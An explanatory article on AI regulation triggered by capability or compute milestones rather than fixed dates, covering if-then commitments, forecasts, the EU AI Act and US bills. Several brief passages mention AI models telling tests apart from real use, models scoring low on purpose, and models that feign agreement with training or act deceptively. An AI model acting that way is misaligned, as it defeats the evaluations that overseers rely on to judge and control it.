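# AI oversight triggered by milestones instead of fixed dates

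## What milestone-triggered oversight is

Milestone-triggered oversight is a way of regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which a new duty starts when the technology reaches a measurable point, such as an amount of computation used to train a model or an ability that a model shows in a test. Under most regulation, companies must instead comply from a date set by a legislature. Fixed dates are awkward for AI because nobody knows how capable AI systems will be in two years.

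The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Only a few companies make frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and how they make them determines the points at which a rule can apply.

### How a frontier model is made

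AI development begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous body of text, computer code and images and trains a neural network to predict it piece by piece, for example by predicting the next word in a passage. The network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the training software adjusts after each round of predictions to make the next round slightly better. A large training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

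A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. A model's abilities can therefore keep rising long after pretraining ends, which is a problem for regulators because a measurement of those abilities may be wrong three months later.

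Internal use comes next. The company's staff have the model write code and run experiments, often before any customer has seen it, and some of that work goes into building the next model. Release comes last. The company may sell access while keeping the weights on its own computers, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is nearly irreversible, since people who have them can remove the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

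A rule can apply at any of these points. A government could require notice or a licence before a pretraining run, pauses for testing during it, approval before internal use or public release, and new tests after release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals in the US Congress. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well. A model that a company uses only to speed up its own research would therefore need testing under the SAFE AI Act but no release approval under the MONITOR Act.

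### Dates, milestones and stages

A date trigger is a calendar date on which a duty comes into force, whatever the technology can do by then. American policy had two examples in December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body known as the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect after an 18-month delay.

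A milestone trigger is a measurable technical event that brings a legal or agreed duty into force. The law containing the duty still takes effect on a particular date, but the duty does not apply until the event happens. The event will pass unnoticed unless somebody is already testing or counting, so even the lightest milestone regime needs some reporting duties that apply from the start.

When a regime has several milestones in sequence, the period between one milestone and the next is a stage with its own duties. Crossing a milestone can start a new stage only for the model that crossed it and its developer, or for every frontier developer at once, on the reasoning that the others will soon be able to build what one company can build today. Proposals often don't specify which, leaving it unclear whether a company can fall under new duties because of a competitor's success.

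Many of these schemes could also use a backstop date, a date by which a duty starts even if no model has reached the milestone. This guards against the milestone going unmet because the test proves unworkable, the testing institute runs out of money, or a developer trains its model to score low.

### The five parts of a milestone rule

The drafters of a milestone rule have to decide what to measure, what threshold triggers the rule, who declares that a model has crossed it, what duty follows, and what would lift or tighten that duty. A hypothetical law on computer break-ins illustrates these decisions.

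The drafters of a rule first choose a quantity to measure. Suppose a public institute keeps 100 replicas of ordinary company networks, sealed off from the internet, and counts how many a model can take over within a day without human help. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a level set on its result is a capability threshold. If the drafters instead chose training compute, the number of operations used to train the model, the level would be a compute threshold. Counting operations is easier than staging break-ins, but it measures what went into the model and gives little direct evidence of what the model can do to a network.

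The drafters set the level that triggers action at 20 networks. Their advisers think serious danger begins at around 50, and the difference of 30 is called the early-warning margin. The drafters want this margin because a model may do better with different instructions or better tools than the institute gave it, and because its developer may improve it between tests.

The institute declares when a model has crossed the threshold. It tests each frontier model within 30 days of the end of pretraining and again after every major round of further training, and the duty starts on the day it publishes a score of 20 or more. A developer can appeal, but the duty applies during the appeal.

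The developer must store the weights under security that outside specialists have certified. It may not release the model until an independent team has spent 30 days trying to make the model produce working attacks and has failed.

Finally, the law needs rules for tightening and lifting its requirements. At a score of 50 networks, the developer must also confine internal use to a sealed laboratory. If defenders improve enough that the same model scores below 20 against up-to-date networks in two consecutive yearly tests, the duty lapses. From 1 January 2029, the backstop date, the storage and release duties apply to every frontier model regardless of score.

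For example, a model might take control of 12 networks in March, and its developer could release it with no further obligation. If an updated version takes control of 23 in June, after more training, the institute publishes the score, and the developer has to secure the weights and hold back the update while the independent team works. The rule works as its drafters wanted in this case, but it leaves a gap if the gain comes instead from new software tools that customers can attach to the version already on sale. The law forbids release above the level but does not cover a model that crosses it after release. The drafters would have to add a duty to withdraw or restrict such a model, and that duty could not recall the weights if the developer had published them in March.

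### Where the idea came from

*Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on 22 May 2023, proposed an early version of milestone-triggered oversight. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before individual countries wrote it into law.

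The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting civilian material to weapons. Its right of access comes from its agreements with states.

The same OpenAI post contains early versions of two other ideas that have lasted. One was an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, took up a related idea in September 2026, which he called pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as slowing the growth of capabilities without halting the training of models. The other idea was a single project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts would join. People who favour a joint project usually cite CERN as an example.

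CERN, founded in 1954, is a European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. In a "CERN for AI", governments would pool money and researchers in a similar shared laboratory.

Of the five parts, OpenAI's sketch was specific only about the duties and the body that would impose them. It named two candidate quantities without choosing between them, gave no figure for either, and did not cover when oversight of an inspected project might end.

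*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 researchers including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, was first posted in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. It calls for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. Because the trigger is automatic, legislators would debate the requirements beforehand and would not have to reopen the debate during an emergency. The paper also calls for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying abilities. Until such laws exist, the paper says, major companies should publish "if-then" commitments that state which safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous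 capabilities in their systems.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses "if-then commitments" as the name of a framework and describes its general form. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. Karnofsky, who had worked on early company policies of this type in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called X a "tripwire". His worked example is an AI model that could advise a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if it would give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

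Once a model has that ability, the developer may not deploy it unless a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may not even store it unless terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Because it is hard to stop exactly at a tripwire, Karnofsky suggested a "buffer", so that these requirements would apply once tests show that a model is close to the dangerous ability. Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six candidate tripwires.

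In his primer, Karnofsky wrote that if-then commitments suit dangers that arrive as a small number of distinct catastrophes, which people can hope to prevent. Harms that build up through many small incidents offer no obvious point for a tripwire, and he thought it might be better to notice and react to those as they develop. He also saw that a commitment could be incomplete. Google DeepMind's safety framework at the time named dangerous capability levels but left the company to decide case by case which protections each one required, so it had the "if" and only part of the "then". He accepted that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" that lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. The clause applies whether or not the company's own model is safe, because one company's promise cannot bind another.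 For the same reason, Karnofsky thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, applies the framework to the past. It imagines the commitments somebody might have written in 2020, such as a pause in AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or feigned agreement with its training. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the imagined list, and the post concludes that companies should pause, as they would have promised to. This argument for pausing is weaker than it looks, because a list drawn up in hindsight can include whatever has already happened. The post is more useful as a warning about how commitments are drafted. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" has no defined threshold, and nobody is responsible for declaring that it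 has been reached, so a milestone like this can pass without anyone being obliged to act.

Karnofsky imagined one to two years of voluntary pledges and experimentation, then industry standards and outside audits, with regulation possible in about two years once the methods had proved practical. Legislative proposals arrived roughly on that schedule, but the methods may not have proved practical by then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because more models could distinguish tests from real use.

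By late 2026, heads of AI companies and members of the US Congress were nonetheless proposing binding versions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, while three congressional proposals would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, called for shared safety standards and proposed that progress past each successive capability threshold depend on showing that safeguards are sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quoted that principle and dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

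## Fixed dates compared with milestones

Suppose two legislators want a law on AI that can run its own research. One expects such a system in 2028 and the other doesn't expect it before 2045, so any date they write into the law will look wrong to at least one of them. They may still agree that any developer that builds such a system must meet certain conditions before using it. Both can vote for that text, even though one expects it to apply almost at once and the other expects it to impose very little burden for twenty years.

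Bengio and colleagues based their case for automatic triggers on this kind of agreement, since a measure has to be politically feasible while people still disagree about timelines. They made a similar point about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can easily show that a model is safe if it can't do much, so people who expect slow progress have little reason to oppose requiring safety cases.

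The agreement is harder to reach than this suggests. The sceptic has to pay for testing from the start and trust that the test won't trigger oversight when nothing dangerous has happened, while the other legislator has to trust that it will trigger oversight in time. People who disagree about when an ability will arrive often do so because they read the same evidence differently, and they may read the test results differently too.

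Another argument for waiting is that lawmakers may not yet know what duties to impose. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day be capable of producing biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers, so the company supported laws requiring disclosure and waited for better evidence. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, and he called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with government power to block a release. He would leave stricter measures until the danger justifies them.

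This approach relies on legislators to notice each new danger and pass a law about it. Amodei worried that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. A milestone rule could save that year because legislators would have settled the duties beforehand. However, they would be writing duties for an ability nobody has seen, which Anthropic thought unwise in 2023. Milestones therefore help most when legislators know what a danger will look like but not when it will arrive.

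### Forecasting records

A legislature that picks a date relies, at least implicitly, on a forecast, and recent forecasts of AI have been poor. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened, and some of the predictions missed by a wide margin. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress.

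| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
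| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem in mathematics of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about the two benchmarks than most of the forecasters he compared himself with. He had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027.

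The errors didn't all go the same way. Todd judges that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He finds that leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also placed developments too early, and a legislature that had used its dates would have acted too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

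The same group's forecasts moved substantially during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had barely changed and that the group felt somewhat more confident in them.

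Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that around 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November every author thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

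In August, these forecasters would have given a legislature a date about a year later than the one they gave in November. Even within the November update, different methods produced central estimates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The revision also depended heavily on a single estimate of one company's speed, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

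The misses in Todd's table are not independent of each other. He traces many of his own to a single uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. It did, but if it had faded, several of the same forecasts might have been too high. The record is good evidence that a date chosen two years ahead may be wrong by a year or more, but weaker evidence that the date will always be too late.

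Fast progress is a problem for milestone rules too. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months. If a law had set its trigger at 40 percent, and the regulator and developers had needed nine months to implement the duties, those duties would have taken effect when models could already solve nearly the whole test.

### The case for dates

With a fixed date, everyone knows when to be ready. A developer can budget for the new work, and audit firms can train people before their first customers arrive. The regulator also has time to hire, which matters because few people can test a frontier model and AI companies pay them well. With a milestone, all three could have to act at short notice, and several developers might cross it in the same month.

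Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, whereas a capability milestone depends on test results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A developer facing an expensive duty will have good technical grounds to contest a positive result, and the regulator will find it hard to defend a negative one.

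Fixed dates also give a developer less reason to conceal what its model can do. Under a milestone rule, a company whose model scores just below the trigger avoids the duty, so it gains from testing less thoroughly or withholding a strong internal result. The regulator depends on these results. If the duty starts on a fixed date, a low score doesn't postpone it.

Fixed dates also have drawbacks. A company may hurry to release a product before the date if the law exempts products already on sale. Companies can also lobby for a later date, and they have less reason to prepare if they think they might get one. And a date can arrive before anyone knows how to comply. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, raises this last problem about OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law. It argues that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated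 prerequisites, although they look like a list. The blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Setting a start date for each obligation would not supply those methods, though it might push somebody to develop them.

### A worked example of timing

Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to arrive after 12, 24 or 48 months. Under one law, a duty takes effect at month 24. Under another, the duty is triggered when a test detects the ability. Detection takes three months and compliance another six, so the duty takes effect nine months after the ability arrives. A third law uses both triggers, and the duty takes effect at whichever point comes first.

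| Ability arrives | Date rule (month 24) | Milestone rule | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 12 months late | 9 months late | 9 months late |
| Month 24 | On time | 9 months late | On time |
| Month 48 | 24 months early | 9 months late | 24 months early |
| Average time with the danger but no duty | 4 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Average time with the duty but no danger | 8 months | None | 8 months |

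The milestone rule has a shorter worst-case gap, 9 months against 12, but a longer average gap. With these delays, its average gap would be shorter only if the chance of the ability arriving at month 12 were above three quarters. A legislature might still prefer the milestone rule if it thinks the last three months of a twelve-month gap would be much worse than the first nine, or if the ability could arrive before month 12.

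The drafters can remove the delay with an early-warning margin. If models reach the trigger nine months before they become dangerous, the duty takes effect on time in all three cases. But the drafters have to set that margin as an amount of ability, such as a number of points on a test, and guess how long models will take to cover it. If progress is twice as fast as they guessed, models cover the margin in four and a half months and the duty takes effect four and a half months late. So a milestone rule still needs a forecast, but of the speed of progress over a fairly short period instead of a date several years away.

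A legislature worried mainly about acting too late could choose month 12. The duty would then never start late, but it would run for an average of 16 months before the danger appeared. Unnecessary incident reports would cost a developer little over that time, but compulsory halts could put it out of business. The case for milestones is therefore strongest for expensive duties, while cheap ones can start on a fixed date.

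### The European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union tried and failed to replace fixed dates with a trigger. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 with a calendar of start dates. Bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, from 2 August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

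The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require, in general terms, suitable risk management, good data and effective human oversight, and leave it to technical standards to explain what a company should do. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by spring 2025, and they missed the deadline. This left companies with a fixed compliance date while the practical details of the requirements were unfinished.

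On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to delay the high-risk rules until it confirmed that there were enough standards, common specifications or guidelines to support compliance. The rules for listed uses would start six months after that decision, and the rules for products twelve months after it. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. For example, a decision on 1 March 2027 would have brought in the rules for listed uses on 1 September, three months before the backstop date.

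Critics of the proposal in industry and the EU institutions complained that nobody would know the start date until the Commission acted, and that companies might then have only six months to comply. Digital-rights groups objected to the delay itself. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while the technology was changing so quickly, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems.

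The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, accepted the delay but rejected the trigger. In March 2026 both argued for fixed dates, and in May they agreed on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The Commission had proposed these dates as backstops, and they became the ordinary start dates. Companies gained certainty, but the rules would no longer start sooner if the standards were ready early.

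This example is only partly relevant to frontier AI. The Commission's trigger depended on whether companies had the tools to comply, not on how capable AI became. The Commission, which had proposed the delay, would also have decided the timing, so a company couldn't estimate the start date by watching a public test score. A capability threshold with a published test might have met less resistance over timing. But the EU's fixed dates also moved. Less than three months before the rules for listed uses were due to start, legislators agreed to postpone them by 16 months, so a company that had prepared on time had spent its money early.

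### Start dates in the American bills

The three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 rely mostly on dates or officials' judgement. Hashim and colleagues called the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act the bill's biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the law passed.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. If these forecasts are even roughly right, the rules could take effect after the period in which they matter most.

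The bill's emergency orders address this at least in part. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and said the sponsors had built the bill to adapt as the technology changes. An emergency order doesn't require a particular test score, so a developer can't avoid one by keeping its model just under a threshold. But the Secretary needs to know about the danger in time. If the government evaluators the bill would place inside companies are among the measures delayed for 18 months, the Secretary will at first depend largely on what developers choose to disclose.

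Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for that bill or for Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, so even a duty that begins on the day of enactment would have little effect until the regulator had staff and working tests. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company could therefore face stricter requirements as it grew, even if its models gained no new abilities.

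Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 proposes a faster timetable. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. An agency can open a programme much sooner than it can write detailed safety standards, so the 90 days and the 18 months aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that Congress could start testing early and bring in the standards later.

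None of these time limits starts to run until a bill passes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law. A milestone rule would also need an act of Congress, so it would not shorten this wait.

### Combining dates and milestones

The simplest combination is a milestone with a backstop date. In the worked example, this reduced the average gap to three months, shorter than under either rule alone, but oversight still started early if the ability took four years to arrive. Moving the backstop later, to month 36, would double the average gap to six months and halve the average unnecessary period to four months.

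Periodic review is less automatic than a backstop date. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change its list of high-risk uses, and lets it adjust the compute threshold for the most demanding duties on general-purpose models without a new law. A review can correct a badly chosen trigger, which a backstop date cannot. But someone has to decide on the change, so a review brings back some of the delay and political argument that an automatic rule is meant to avoid.

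A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 combines a fixed start date with thresholds that determine which developers it covers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two restrictions that would take effect from 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of its compute that a developer may use for frontier research. The second would require a developer to wait a set period after changing a frontier model's weights before using that model to automate frontier research. Both would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer that first meets both thresholds in 2028 would become subject to the restrictions then. The AI Futures Project supports the bill and has advised one of its co-sponsors.

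*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted on the forum LessWrong, puts every frontier developer on one yearly schedule. Before training, each company tells the regulator how it expects the model to behave and what would make the company stop the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum permitted size of a training run. It treats all finished models submitted by 30 June as arriving at the same time, and takes later ones in order of arrival. The regulator then has six months for testing, and rivals may get limited access to look for unsafe behaviour that it has missed. On 31 December it approves the models that passed for commercial use.

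If no model of the new size passes the tests, the regulator postpones the next increase in size until one does. Each increase therefore has a fixed earliest date but happens only after a successful test. If some models pass, safety researchers can study them during the following year and use them to design tests for the next generation. Models two or three generations behind need no oversight.

The shared deadline is meant to remove the reward for rushing. A company that finishes training in February can't sell its model sooner than one that finishes in June, so it may as well spend the extra months being careful. This effect comes from the fixed interval between starting and selling, so it would probably remain if companies started at different times. The regulator could raise the limit slightly every month and give each model the same interval, which would also spread out the regulator's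 work.

The plan depends heavily on the size of training runs as a measure of danger. *Rolling Thresholds* acknowledges that the plan has no settled way to handle improvements made after training, or models that become more capable by using more computation on each answer. Better training methods are a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms improve about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, after three years a run of a given size would match one nearly 16 times larger at the start, and by then the plan would have removed oversight from runs of the smaller size. One commenter on the paper feared that a company making a sudden algorithmic advance would be tempted to use the model internally without ever submitting it. On such concerns, *Rolling Thresholds* says that regulators can count compute and run tests prepared in advance, but probably can't be trusted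 to recognise a new algorithmic advance.

The same commenter expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause as models approached superintelligence, because every such model would be somewhat dangerous. The plan's safeguard against permanent refusal would not prevent such a pause. Old sizes eventually leave oversight, which is meant to ensure that a developer faces a delay at worst. But a size becomes old only when larger ones replace it. If no model passes and the regulator keeps postponing the next increase, no larger sizes arrive, and the rejected models stay under oversight indefinitely.

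## Which quantities can serve as triggers

Most existing rules with a trigger use training compute, as *Rolling Thresholds* does. A developer can estimate it before training starts and has little room to dispute it afterwards. But training compute is only loosely related to danger, and it became a worse guide during 2026. Most of the alternatives are closer to what legislators worry about, but regulators get the information later or have more trouble checking it.

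### Training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND. C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (another word for the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits the training text. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. The network needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

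C = 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

In many current models only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and N then counts only those.

This model is above the European threshold but below the American one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10<sup>26</sup>.

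An outsider can check a developer's figure against its hardware. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training keeps them 40 percent busy. The cluster then performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations a second. It would need about 104 days to train the model above and 289 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate whether the model crosses a threshold without seeing the model.

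*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that there is no agreed standard for which operations to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a regulated model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

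The choice can decide whether a law applies. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses another 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which software rewards the model for solving problems, the total rises to 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model then exceeds the American threshold if the law counts reinforcement learning, but is far below it if the law counts only pretraining.

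### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, a model that needs C operations today will need only C/g<sup>t</sup> after t years. At an assumed threefold gain a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. At the 2.5-fold gain that Bengio and colleagues estimate, it would take 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An older estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, also works out to about 2.5 times a year. At these rates, within about two and a half years a developer could use a tenth of the compute to build the kind of model for which legislators chose the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

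On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected the pace to increase as AI does more of the research. He also said that reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules.

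*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), went further on the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10<sup>26</sup>, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. He doubts that the total compute for one run shows how capable the resulting model is, but he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

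McCandlish's "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, points out that his figure includes training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning can't account for the missing operations. But Vladimir Nesov commented on the post that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For illustration, he supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and that methods found since then have cut the requirement about threefold. If these outsider's guesses are right, Fable 5 was well above the American threshold, and an equally capable model trained with the newer methods would fall almost exactly on it.

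Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than the usual corporate advice on thresholds. But at the rates above, a tenfold cut offsets only two to two and a half years of better algorithms, so a legislature that lowers its threshold once should expect to lower it again.

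A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Developers well behind the frontier eventually cross the threshold too, while a more efficient competitor with a better model may stay below it.

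### Compute at the time of use

Training compute also does not reflect how people use a model. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> for the 400-billion-parameter model, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. If a customer lets the model reason for a million tokens first, the compute rises 2,000-fold to 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and the model may solve a problem that it would otherwise have got wrong. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in both cases.

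A law could instead count the compute used to run a model, but the total would mostly reflect the model's popularity. Hundreds of millions of people asking for recipes could use far more compute than the training run did. Compute per task is a better sign of what the model might achieve, but the developer doesn't know before release how much compute customers will use on their hardest problems. Regulators could deal with this by measuring the model's abilities at several levels of compute per task and extrapolating.

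### Tests of dangerous abilities

Capability thresholds usually concern weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For weapons, testers can ask the model expert-written questions, or compare how well novices do harmless laboratory work with and without its help. The questions are quick to run but don't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, and a laboratory study can take months. Cyberattacks are easier to test because a model either takes over a simulated network or doesn't, and software can check which happened. For AI research, testers typically give the model engineering problems like those a company's own staff work on and compare its results with those of human engineers.

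Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have proposed an AI research milestone called "Automated Coder". The group's *How to pace the US frontier* describes it as the full automation of software engineering, and models what would happen if limits on how companies use their compute began once they reached it. The group's forecasts use a lay-off test, in which a company chooses between its engineers and its AI. The test is easy to understand but awkward in a statute, because no company ever has to make that choice. A regulator would have to look at something observable, such as how much AI speeds up research. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan wants developers to track this speed-up, along with how far people remain involved in the work. Both figures would have to come largely from the developer's own records.

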